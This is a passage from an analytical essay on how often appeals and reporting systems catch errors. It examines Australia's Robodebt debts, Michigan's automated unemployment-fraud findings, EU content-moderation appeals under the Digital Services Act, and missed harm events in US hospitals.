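1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in 1,000 and N is 5,000, the result is more than 99%. So even if appeals correct only 0.1% of individual debts, they are almost certain to expose the rule.

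Appeals in Australia did expose the flaw in income averaging. Several tribunal members set debts aside because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had a legal duty to give due regard to such rulings. If officials disagreed with one, they could appeal to the tribunal's second tier. The Department of Human Services disagreed with the rulings but did not refer them for a possible appeal, although its arrangements with Social Services required it to. It complied with the tribunal's decision in each case but kept averaging other people's income.

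All four steps from an error to its correction took place: the check covered these cases, people triggered it, the tribunal judged correctly, and the department carried out the remedy, though only for the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. An appeal to the second tier would have made the reasoning public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the silence had shielded Social Services from bad publicity. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable.

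Most of the scheme was still to come. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* cites about 929,000 reviews of recipients' income under versions of Robodebt that began in early 2017 or later. Not all of these reviews led to debts. The judge who approved a first settlement in 2021 thought much of the hardship had been avoidable. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes his view that the government should have either followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed, so that a court could settle the question.

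The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have challenged the rule without waiting for an appeal. His office opened an investigation in 2017 and asked whether averaging was legal. Social Services initially gave him a new in-house opinion supporting the practice, but not its 2014 advice that the practice conflicted with the law. When he pressed for that advice, officials supplied it with an explanation that the Royal Commission found to be untrue. He then reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report for years to answer critics.

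Two people took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Madeleine Masterton's, government lawyers told the department that it could defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt to nil and hope that the case would end. The department chose to recalculate. Deanna Amato, the second applicant, had lost a tax refund of A$1,700 to a supposed debt of more than A$2,700, which Centrelink reduced to A$1.48 after she sued. Such corrections can protect a faulty rule by satisfying the person whose case might have overturned it. Amato's case still ended in a settlement, with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. In November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

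### Refunds and compensation

Once the government gave up the rule, it could correct past debts without waiting for individual appeals. In 2020 it announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The refunds totalled A$746 million and went to about 381,000 people. By comparison, the tribunal had set aside or varied 151 debts by March 2018.

Compensation for the harm took longer. A class action ended in 2021 with a settlement of about A$112 million for people from whom the government had recovered money. The commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class applied to appeal against the settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. Beach approved the new settlement in June 2026. Payments to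 people who choose an individual assessment of their losses may continue until July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

This time people had to claim compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) stated that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to it, though the court later admitted those who registered by mid-May. SBS put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, or 29% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Some of the others may have thought the likely payment, a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, too small to bother with. But even after a royal commission and years of publicity, far fewer people registered than had received the refunds.

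### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS went into service in October 2013. According to Kohl, a law professor at Wayne State University, it could make determinations without human review. A fraud finding was much more serious than a bill for overpaid benefits. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from a person's wages or tax refunds, and that the accused had 30 days to contest the finding.

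Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the cases from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

| Fraud cases, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
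|---|---|---|---|
| Not appealed, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Not appealed, passed by the computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | not stated | at most 4,955 |

People had thus appealed about 7% of the findings. If the mass review was right, some 44,100 of the 62,784 findings that nobody appealed were wrong. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of all the errors:

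4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 44,100) ≈ 10%

The state's auditor general found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. If the other 92% of the 4,955 cases ended in reversals, the correction rate was about 9%. The agency said judges had reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers all kinds of decisions. If the same share applied to the fraud cases, the correction rate would be about 4%.

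Based on the auditor's figure, people contested an estimated 9% of the wrong findings and 2% of the correct ones. Wrongly accused people were therefore several times more likely to appeal than those correctly accused, but about nine in ten still did not.

The mass review is an imperfect measure of error because agency staff judged their own agency's work. They may have upheld some findings to limit the agency's liability, or reversed doubtful ones because the courts, the press and a congressman were watching. The error rate also varied greatly between batches. An early review, conducted with the US Department of Labor, found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the source of the often repeated 93% error rate. In the complete review, the rate was about 70% for cases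 that nobody had appealed.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could also still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The error in those cases was the accusation of fraud and the penalty that came with it. The reversal rate was lower for cases that investigators saw, which suggests that they caught some of these errors, although the computer may have sent them the stronger cases. Investigators still left thousands of wrong findings in place.

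As in Australia, appeals produced evidence of a wider fault. Government Technology reports that judges' decisions and internal records suggested problems with data that MiDAS had imported from a 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this, but a spokeswoman told Northern Express that it turned off the automated fraud findings in August 2015. Unlike Australia, which had corrected individual debts while keeping its rule, Michigan dropped the rule but left most of the old findings in place. Collection continued until January 2017, when a federal court approved an agreement that barred the state from pursuing people unless its staff had reviewed the case, affirmed the finding and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

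Both governments had a financial reason not to look for errors. Australia expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In Michigan, penalties went into a fund that grew from $3.1 million to $155 million after 2011, according to a Guardian article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

### Why people did not appeal

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides the path from an injury to a legal dispute into three steps, called naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person recognises that an experience has been harmful. In blaming, they hold someone else responsible and believe that something might be done about it. In claiming, they ask that party for a remedy. If the party refuses, or delays in a way that amounts to refusing, there is a dispute. In one of the paper's examples, a shipyard worker with a lung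 disease has to stop regarding breathlessness as a normal result of installing insulation, then hold his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and then ask for compensation. Appeal bodies hear only from people who complete all three steps.

Many people in Australia and Michigan could not start an appeal in time because they did not know they had been accused. Centrelink wrote to former recipients at the postal addresses or online accounts it had on file, which were often years out of date. National Legal Aid describes a man who learned of his debt only when Centrelink took his tax refund. In Michigan, the state auditor found that the unemployment agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

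Even people who received a notice had to realise it was wrong before they would appeal. Australia's notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. Some people had confirmed their employer's annual total online because it was correct, without being warned that the computer would average it. They had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

Shame made it harder for people to blame the government. Janine, a 64-year-old client of Victoria Legal Aid, found it hard to talk about her debt because everyone assumed she had done something wrong, as she had once assumed of others. David Blanchard, a lawyer for people accused in Michigan, told Northern Express that even his clients' families took the accusation as a sign of guilt. Felstiner and colleagues use examples in which an injured person has to find someone to blame, but these people were injured by an official statement that they were to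 blame.

People who made a claim then had to prove it. The Australian department wanted payslips from years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or did not help. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Even a free appeal takes time, and National Legal Aid's clients reported taking time off work to deal with their debts. Centrelink reduced Janine's debt after she got legal help but said she still owed some of it. She paid the rest because she feared further fees.

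### Where most people dropped out

Felstiner and colleagues argue that most people drop out at the early steps, and that naming may matter most. The Australian figures only partly support this. In the 2015 pilots, about 40% of recipients contacted the department, so around 60% dropped out before disputing anything. But from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. If 40% of those recipients responded, it heard from 8,000 people a week, yet only 450 people appealed to the tribunal in 21 months. Many of the others will have explained the discrepancy, accepted the debt or had it recalculated. Even so, many people may have dropped out after first contacting the department, when its procedures determined how far a complaint could go. Michigan's figures do not distinguish people who never saw a notice from those who saw it and gave up.

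The three steps help predict which reforms would have reached these people. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that easier access to courts mainly benefits people who have already turned a grievance into a claim. Free lawyers at the tribunal would have helped Janine more than the man who did not know he had a debt. The Royal Commission made recommendations that could help both. It wanted officials to identify tribunal rulings with wider significance and alert senior staff to them, and the tribunal's successor to publish such rulings in social security cases. One person's appeal could then lead to corrections for people who had not yet named the problem.

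An agency can also look for errors without waiting for an appeal. Felstiner and colleagues noted that researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loans by inspecting the loan documents, whether or not the buyers had noticed a problem. Michigan similarly reviewed its 62,784 files, about two years after it switched off the automated findings.

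## Appeals against content moderation in the European Union

Large social media platforms make hundreds of millions of decisions a year to remove posts or restrict accounts, often automatically. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 2024, requires platforms to tell affected users about these decisions, the reasons for them and how to challenge them. European users should therefore at least know that they have a decision to appeal, unlike many of the people accused in Australia and Michigan.

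According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions with the platforms in two years. The platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million. To judge how well appeals work as a check, we also need to know how many decisions the platforms made and how many were wrong. The total number of decisions can be found, with some difficulty.

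### Routes for challenging a decision

A user can first complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. In early 2025, Facebook and Instagram took a median of less than an hour to decide a complaint. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the Commission's provisional finding that Meta, which owns both platforms, does not give users adequate means to challenge decisions. One objection was that users could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

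The second route is a certified outside body that settles disputes. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports nine of these bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and users usually pay nothing, though the Hungarian body charges a small fee. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their rulings. A court can issue a binding judgment, but few people would sue over a single post.

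Facebook and Instagram users whose complaints fail may also be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta set up. The board takes very few cases, so it corrects hardly any individual errors. Its recommendations could matter more, because they can lead Meta to change its rules. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. For the first time, the board is reviewing Meta's approach to disabling accounts.

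### Facebook and Instagram, January to June 2025

Meta publishes enough figures to trace its decisions through to the rulings of outside bodies. The table uses Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and its companion report on Instagram (2025). The percentages are approximate because some complaints and reversals concern decisions from an earlier period.

| Decisions in the EU, January to June 2025 | Number | Contested | Reversed, if contested | Share of all decisions reversed |
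|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, posts removed | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Facebook, Marketplace listings removed | 10.1 million | 1.4% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Facebook, accounts closed for "account integrity" | 106.3 million | 2.7% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Facebook, accounts closed for other reasons | 2.4 million | 40% | 32% | 12.6% |
| Instagram, posts removed | 14.3 million | 10.4% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Instagram, accounts closed for "account integrity" | 37.2 million | 23% | 34% | 7.7% |
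| Instagram, accounts closed for other reasons | 6.5 million | 52% | 51% | 26.3% |

These rows contain about 201 million decisions. Users contested 19.6 million of them, and Meta reversed 6.8 million, or 3.4% of all the decisions. In the same six months, Meta received only 732 rulings from outside bodies, about one for every 17,000 complaints that had not led to a reversal, and 490 of these rulings went against it. Meta reports that it implemented the decisions in 32% of Facebook disputes and 23% of Instagram disputes. That is about 140 rulings if the percentages refer only to those against Meta, or about 210 if they refer to all of them.

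Appeal rates vary widely around the overall figure of about 10%. Many of the accounts closed for "account integrity" were presumably fake, and the operator of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each closure. Among Instagram accounts closed for other reasons, users contested about half the closures and won about half of those disputes, so more than a quarter of the closed accounts were restored. That share is far higher than in the insurance and debt cases, perhaps because users are likely to notice losing an account and can complain easily.

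Users do not always contest removals most often where they are most likely to succeed. On Facebook, they contested 21% of removals for hateful conduct but won only 12% of those cases. They contested fewer than 3% of the 1.6 million removals under the cybersecurity rules, yet Meta restored the post in about 94% of those cases. If uncontested removals had been wrong equally often, Meta would have made almost 1.5 million errors under these rules. The true number could be far lower, because people who post malicious links would probably not contest their removal.

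### Appeal rates on other platforms

Platforms used to publish transparency reports in different formats. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a common template that the largest platforms first used for July to December 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the complaints from these reports. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the complaints whose outcome they disclosed (17.7 million of 45.3 million).

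*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports the number of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, which make up the great majority of moderation decisions. Combining the two sources gives an approximate appeal rate for each platform.

| Platform, July to December 2025 | Decisions | Complaints per 100 decisions | Reversed, if contested | Reversals per 100 decisions |
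|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 6.0 | 46% | 2.8 |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 3.9 | 30% | 1.2 |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 million | 9.0 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 15.5 | 40% | 6.2 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 | 12% | 0.1 |

The complaint figures for Facebook and Instagram are inferred from two entries in the data whose size and reversal rate fit Meta's figures for the previous half-year. The complaints may also include some from people whose reports a platform had rejected, which would make the rates slightly too high.

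The number of decisions is a bigger source of uncertainty. Platforms must also submit each moderation decision to a public database, but Trujillo and colleagues found that the counts there often differ from those in the platforms' reports. Snapchat reported 19.8 million decisions of this kind, but the database contains only about 690,000. Its appeal rate is either 0.7% or 19%, depending on which count is used. Using the database count would raise TikTok's rate from 6% to about 9%.

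Services also seem to define complaints differently. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without any outcomes, and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that people contested. Platforms can also suspend users who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard counted 1.5 million such suspensions at YouTube in six months, compared with 7 million complaints. YouTube may have received a lot of spam or excluded some people with a valid case, and its low reversal rate is consistent with either explanation.

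### Rulings on content the reviewer has not seen

People submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, and 85.5% of the rulings went against the platform. Many of the rulings came from reviewers who had not seen the content, so the high rate does not necessarily mean that platforms had been wrong in most of these cases.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* explains how this happens. The centre, one of the outside bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. After accepting a dispute, it asks the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to an account's closure. If the platform does not supply it within 30 days, the centre can issue a default ruling in the user's favour.

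It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, about 12,400 of which were eligible. By the end of March it had ruled on 10,285 of them, taking 65 days on average.

| Subject of dispute | Eligible disputes | Rulings after seeing the content | Platform overruled in those | Default rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed accounts | more than 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| Removed posts | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
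| Posts left up | nearly 5,000 | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| All | about 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Appeals Centre Europe decided against the platforms in 88% of cases when default rulings are counted, but in 59% of cases where it could see the content. This difference matters when interpreting the 85.5% for all outside bodies, which probably includes many default rulings. At User Rights, another outside body, platforms' decisions failed in 84.4% of concluded cases but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. The European Commission counted an overturn rate of only 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The centre began accepting disputes about closed accounts in June 2025, and the default rulings that followed may account for much of the later increase.

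Thousands of people use the check to dispute closed accounts, but the reviewer can hardly ever judge the case. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. The centre reports that some platforms send only the text of the user's profile, while others say they cannot find the content. The centre says, however, that users have supplied all the details it had agreed with the platforms for locating it. Platforms have also argued that some of these disputes fall outside the law. A closure may rest on a history of behaviour instead of a single post, which would make the case harder to send to the reviewer.

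The centre can reach a decision more often when a post was left up, because it does not depend entirely on the platform to see it. If the post is still online, the reviewer can follow the user's link. Nobody outside the platform can look up a removed post this way.

User Rights has had a similar experience. Eder and colleagues report that 66% of rulings in its disputes about restricted content rested on missing information, and nearly all of these rulings favoured the user. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. But the Austrian body also reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms had hindered about 44% of its admissible cases.

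### Whether platforms follow the rulings

TikTok usually follows the rulings of User Rights, but Meta seldom does. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched the body's view in almost 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which User Rights upheld the platform's decision, so they overstate how often platforms reverse their decisions. User Rights also calculated that complainants got what they wanted, either from the ruling or because the platform gave way earlier, 69% of the time for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and less than 7% for Meta.

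Meta's own figures are higher, at 32% for Facebook and 23% for Instagram, but they cover rulings from all outside bodies in the first half of 2025. Even by these figures, Meta did not carry out most of the rulings against it.

Appeals Centre Europe saw the content before ruling on a group of more than 1,000 disputes about hateful posts. It overruled the platforms in 68% of them, but knew of only a handful of cases in which the platforms had then acted. In the rest, they had rejected the ruling or had not replied. A platform has some reason to ignore a default ruling, since nobody outside has examined whether its decision was wrong, but that reason does not apply to these disputes. The centre does not receive consistent data on compliance, so it cannot calculate a compliance rate for all its rulings.

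Some platforms reconsider a decision as soon as they learn of a dispute. At User Rights, this settled 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. These corrections do not require a ruling, but the user still has to find the outside body and file a dispute.

### Harmful posts left up

When a platform wrongly removes a post, its author has a reason to complain, but someone whose threat or scam is wrongly left up does not. To appeal that mistake, somebody else has to see the post, report it, learn that the platform has rejected the report and contest the decision.

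Facebook received about 1.9 million complaints in the first half of 2025 from people who had reported posts. It removed the post in 9.8% of these cases, whereas people who contested the removal of their own posts succeeded 35% of the time. Meta does not give the total number of reports it rejected, so we cannot calculate the overall appeal rate for rejected reports.

Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users reporting posts as illegal and took no action on about 527,000. It separately counted 6,296 complaints from people who had reported content on legal grounds, equal to 1.2% of the notices without action. These complaints succeeded 43% of the time. If the count is complete, people contested decisions to leave up allegedly illegal posts roughly one-eighth as often as authors contested the removal of their own posts.

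Complaints from people who have reported content are also easy to miscount. Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, received 153 of them in the second half of 2025 and classed 144 as invalid, meaning that they did not contest an earlier decision. Some people, for example, had used the appeal form to report something new. Of the nine real appeals, one succeeded. The success rate is 0.7% or 11%, depending on whether the invalid appeals are counted. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 complaints for the previous half-year, of which 159 were invalid and none succeeded.

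Tumblr users filed 8,288 appeals against restrictions on their own posts or accounts. Automattic approved 42% of them, or 47% excluding duplicates. Hardly anyone appealed a decision to leave something up, but a regulator who saw only the total number of appeals might conclude that people were using the system for both kinds of appeal.

Organised groups can fill part of this gap. Three civil society organisations from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium filed the disputes about hateful posts that platforms largely ignored. These make up about half of the left-up posts that Appeals Centre Europe could judge. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match in March 2026. The centre had judged 20 of these disputes when it published its report, and found in every case that Instagram should have removed the comment.

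Such groups choose which posts to contest, so their success rate does not show how often platforms are wrong. The centre overruled platforms in 70% of disputes about hate speech they had left up, but in only 31% of disputes about misinformation. Platforms may handle misinformation better, or people may be worse at recognising which misinformation breaks the rules.

Most harmful posts may never draw a complaint. The new reports include recall, the share of violating content that a platform's automated tools find. Trujillo and colleagues list a recall of 52% for Facebook and 0.15% for YouTube's user content. The YouTube figure is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others. Facebook's would mean that its tools miss almost half of the violations, leaving them to human reviewers and users. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company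 has relied more on user reports for less severe violations since January 2025, so even the first check on those posts often depends on somebody noticing them.

### Random samples of decisions

Meta checks samples of the posts it has removed, whether or not anyone contested the removal, and estimates what share broke its rules. It calls this share precision. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a related estimate of the total number of posts the company has wrongly removed.

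In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. If the same was true of the 38.1 million posts that Facebook and Instagram removed in the EU in the following six months, between 3.8 million and 7.6 million of those removals would have been wrongful. Meta restored 1.35 million posts after complaints, which would have corrected at most 18% to 35% of the errors. The lower end is close to the share of wrongful refusals that US insurers reversed in the 2019 sample.

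This estimate is weak. Meta's error rate was global, and the company says it has since made fewer mistakes. If it had halved the rate in Europe, the share corrected could be as high as 71%. Meta also judged its own decisions. Its reviewers may share the misunderstanding that led to a removal, and the company has an interest in a low error rate.

Other published error rates are hard to reconcile with the outcomes of complaints. TikTok reported a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025. If that held for all 258.7 million of its decisions, about 6.2 million were wrong, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million after complaints. Either the precision figure is too high, TikTok reversed some correct decisions, or the two figures cover different content.

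An independent sample would help to settle such questions and could also explain differences between languages. In early 2025, Meta reversed 23.1% of automated actions on Italian content on Facebook, but only 6.6% on Instagram. Facebook's tools may have made more mistakes in Italian, or its users may have been quicker to complain, and the reversal rates alone are not enough to tell which.

No outside body appears to have published a random sample of this kind. The public database contains about 630 million decisions from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, but the entries do not identify the posts, so an outsider could draw a random sample but could not judge the decisions in it. The largest platforms must undergo an outside audit every year, as KPMG explains. An auditor with access to removed posts could have specialists judge a few hundred of them again, as the US inspector general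 did with insurers' refusals.

For harmful posts left up, the sample would have to include posts that nobody had reported. Many of these posts are public, so access is less of an obstacle, but violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 broke the rules, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations. Reviewers would need either a much larger sample or one that included more posts from categories where they expected violations, with the results weighted to correct for this.

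## Incident reports in US hospitals

Hospital patients often cannot tell that their treatment has harmed them, so hospitals rely largely on staff to report it. A nurse, doctor or other employee who notices harm or a near miss is supposed to file an incident report, a short account of what happened and how it affected the patient. Patient safety staff can then look for the cause and change how the hospital works, which rarely undoes the harm but may protect later patients.

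HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reproduces a typical report from October 2008. Nurses had walked a patient to the bathroom several times, but she got up unassisted and fell. Someone logged the fall five minutes later. A reviewer added that she complained of rib pain, that radiology found no injury, and that staff had updated her care plan.

Medicare requires hospitals to track errors and harm, analyse the causes and take preventive action. All 189 hospitals in the 2012 study had a general reporting system, and CMS had accepted 98% of the hospitals as meeting its conditions because an accreditation body had approved them. The accreditors said their inspectors mostly look at how a hospital uses its information, and examine how it collects the information only if they see evidence of a problem. Inspectors will see little such evidence at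 a hospital whose system misses most harm.

### Finding harm without a report

To find out how much harm hospitals miss, HHS OIG reviewed medical records, looking for harm events whether or not anyone had reported them. In a 2022 report, it identified 299 harm events in a random sample of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. A quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients had suffered at least one.

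The review had two stages, like an earlier one of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. In the earlier review, medical coders looked for diagnoses that patients did not have on admission, and nurses searched the records for signs of possible harm. Patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days were also flagged. Physicians then read the records of the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 events.

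The nurses used a list of triggers, which are clues in a patient's record that prompt a closer look. For example, a dose of an emergency rescue drug may mean that an earlier drug harmed the patient. According to AHRQ PSNet, a federal website on patient safety, studies have found this method more efficient at detecting harm than any other published method. It still misses harm that nobody wrote down, so there were probably more than 299 events.

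HHS OIG counted any harm that resulted from medical care, whether or not an error caused it, and concluded that better care would have prevented 43% of the events. The share of events that hospitals recorded is therefore not quite an activation rate.

### From 299 events to 11 changes

In 2023, HHS OIG asked the hospitals what they had recorded about each event and how they had responded. It published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The report counted an event as captured if it appeared in the hospital's incident reporting system or another surveillance system, even if nobody had filed a report by hand.

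| Stage | Harm events |
|---|---|
| Found by record review | 299 |
| Hospital answered the survey | 266 |
| Captured | 94 |
| Not captured | about 130 |
| Unclear whether captured | about 42 |
| Captured, with enough information about the follow-up | 48 |
| Investigated | 17 |
| Followed by improvements | 11 |

The headline figure was that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of events, but Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% (94 out of 266), if hospitals had captured none of the unclear events, and about 51%, if they had captured all of them.

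Weighting does not seem to matter here, although it changed the result for HHS OIG's sample of insurers' refusals. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the share of events captured as 35%, which matches the raw count. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), gives 15 of 94 events as 16.0%, which is also the unweighted share.

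The range from 35% to 51% accounts only for unclear answers. Hospitals gave no response about 33 events, and including these widens the range to between 31% and 57%. Sampling error adds about six percentage points at each end, or slightly more because some patients suffered several events.

HHS OIG had enough information about the follow-up for 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 (35%), and 11 (23%) led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. Of all 266 harm events, only those 11 (4%) are known to have led to an improvement. If the 48 were typical of captured events, the actual share was between 8% and 12%.

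Patients could sometimes make up for a missing report by complaining, but only if they knew what had happened. According to TechTarget, hospitals told patients about roughly a third of the harm events.

### Reports to outside authorities

CMS requires hospitals to report certain infections to a national system run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and can reduce its payments to those that do not. As of October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia also required hospitals to report certain harmful events, often only the most serious.

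HHS OIG's reviewers found that 15 of the 94 captured events met CMS reporting requirements, state reporting requirements, or both. Hospitals had reported five of the 15: four of the nine infections covered by CMS requirements and one of the eight events covered by state requirements (two events fell under both). With only 15 events, a 95% confidence interval for the share reported runs from about 12% to 62%. HHS OIG also counted an event as unreported if the hospital did not know whether it had been reported, so the true number reported may be higher.

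Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths. One patient had waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital could not confirm whether anyone had reported the event to the state. In other cases, staff had misread the rules. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient already had the infection on arrival, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

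These figures exclude events that the hospital never captured. In the 2008 sample, 35 of 293 events met state reporting requirements, and hospitals reported three. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* attributes most of that gap to the failure of hospitals' own systems to identify the events. The newer figures show that many reportable events go unreported even when a hospital has recorded them.

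The rules also cover only part of the harm. *Only 13% of hospital-onset sepsis meets HAI reporting criteria* (Taylor, 2026) describes a study in which 87% of the sepsis cases that began in hospital did not meet the criteria for reportable infections, so even perfect compliance with those criteria would have left them unreported.

### Why staff did not record the harm

Hospital staff said they did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, seeing them instead as known complications, side effects or part of the normal course of care. They found another 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and 4% came to light only after discharge. Recording was not standard practice for 16%. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that several hospitals required a record only if the patient died or suffered serious injury.

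Staff said that their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events, or about ten. By the hospitals' own standards, the systems had captured 94 of about 104 events, or 90%, excluding the unclear ones. By HHS OIG's standard, they had captured 35% to 51%. A hospital that checked only whether staff followed its reporting policy could conclude that the system worked well.

Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) argues that futility discourages reporting more than fear does, because staff learn that nothing changes when they speak up. The low number of investigations makes this plausible. But the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, thinks staff far more often fail to recognise an event as harm. The survey answers fit the agency's view better. However, hospitals gave those answers, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear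 or resignation may never have told the hospital why.

If the agency is right, staff did not recognize most of the harm they failed to report. Felstiner and colleagues called this step naming, and some complaints about automated debts failed at it too. Showing staff what counts as harm would then help more than encouraging them to speak up. HHS OIG recommended a list of potentially reportable events for this purpose in 2012. In 2025 it asked federal agencies to agree on common definitions, a recommendation it lists as unimplemented. It also recommended that CMS make sure hospital inspectors prioritize the rules on tracking and preventing harm, but closed that recommendation in November 2025 even though CMS had not carried it out.

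### Comparison with the 2012 study

The 2012 study found that hospitals had captured 40 of 293 events, or 14%. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, so the difference between 14% and the 35% to 51% found ten years later may not reflect a large improvement.

The earlier study looked for events only in incident reporting systems, which it defined broadly enough to include specialised logs, such as those for infections and skin wounds. The later study also counted events captured by other surveillance systems. Of the events captured in 2018, hospitals flagged 54% through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time patient monitoring. The increase may therefore have come largely from hospitals searching for harm themselves, rather than from staff becoming more willing to report it.

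The earlier study also had no separate category for unclear answers. If it counted doubtful cases as not captured, the fairest comparison is between 14% and 35%. HHS OIG also waited longer to ask its questions for the later study, about five years instead of about two, which probably made it harder for hospitals to find their records.

Hospitals now seem to investigate a smaller share of the events they capture. They investigated 28 of the 40 events captured in 2008, and 17 of the 48 captured events from 2018 that had enough information. Five of the 40 events from 2008 led to a change in policy or practice, and 11 of the 48 from 2018 led to some improvement. The later study counted staff training as an improvement, and it is unclear whether the earlier one would have.

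Recording more harm has not obviously made patients safer. The share of Medicare patients harmed was 27% in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The 2018 figure might have been higher without the additional records, but these figures give little reason to assume that better recording prevents much harm by itself.

### Whether hospitals should record every harm

Hospital staff reasonably object to the way HHS OIG counts events, because many treatments have side effects that doctors expect and accept, and a report on each one might bury the few that reveal something new. Recording every event in the sample would have produced two to three times as many records, and hospitals did not investigate most of the events they had already recorded. They said they skipped investigations because the harm was not preventable, was a known risk of treatment, or had a cause they had already identified and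 dealt with.

Woodward (2026), in *Myths related to incident reporting*, argues that incident reports are brief prompts for further inquiry and can never measure how safe a system is. On this view, it matters little that staff report only a small share of incidents, as long as the reports they do file are useful. One good report about a faulty pump might be enough for a hospital to replace all its pumps, just as one successful appeal could have ended income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

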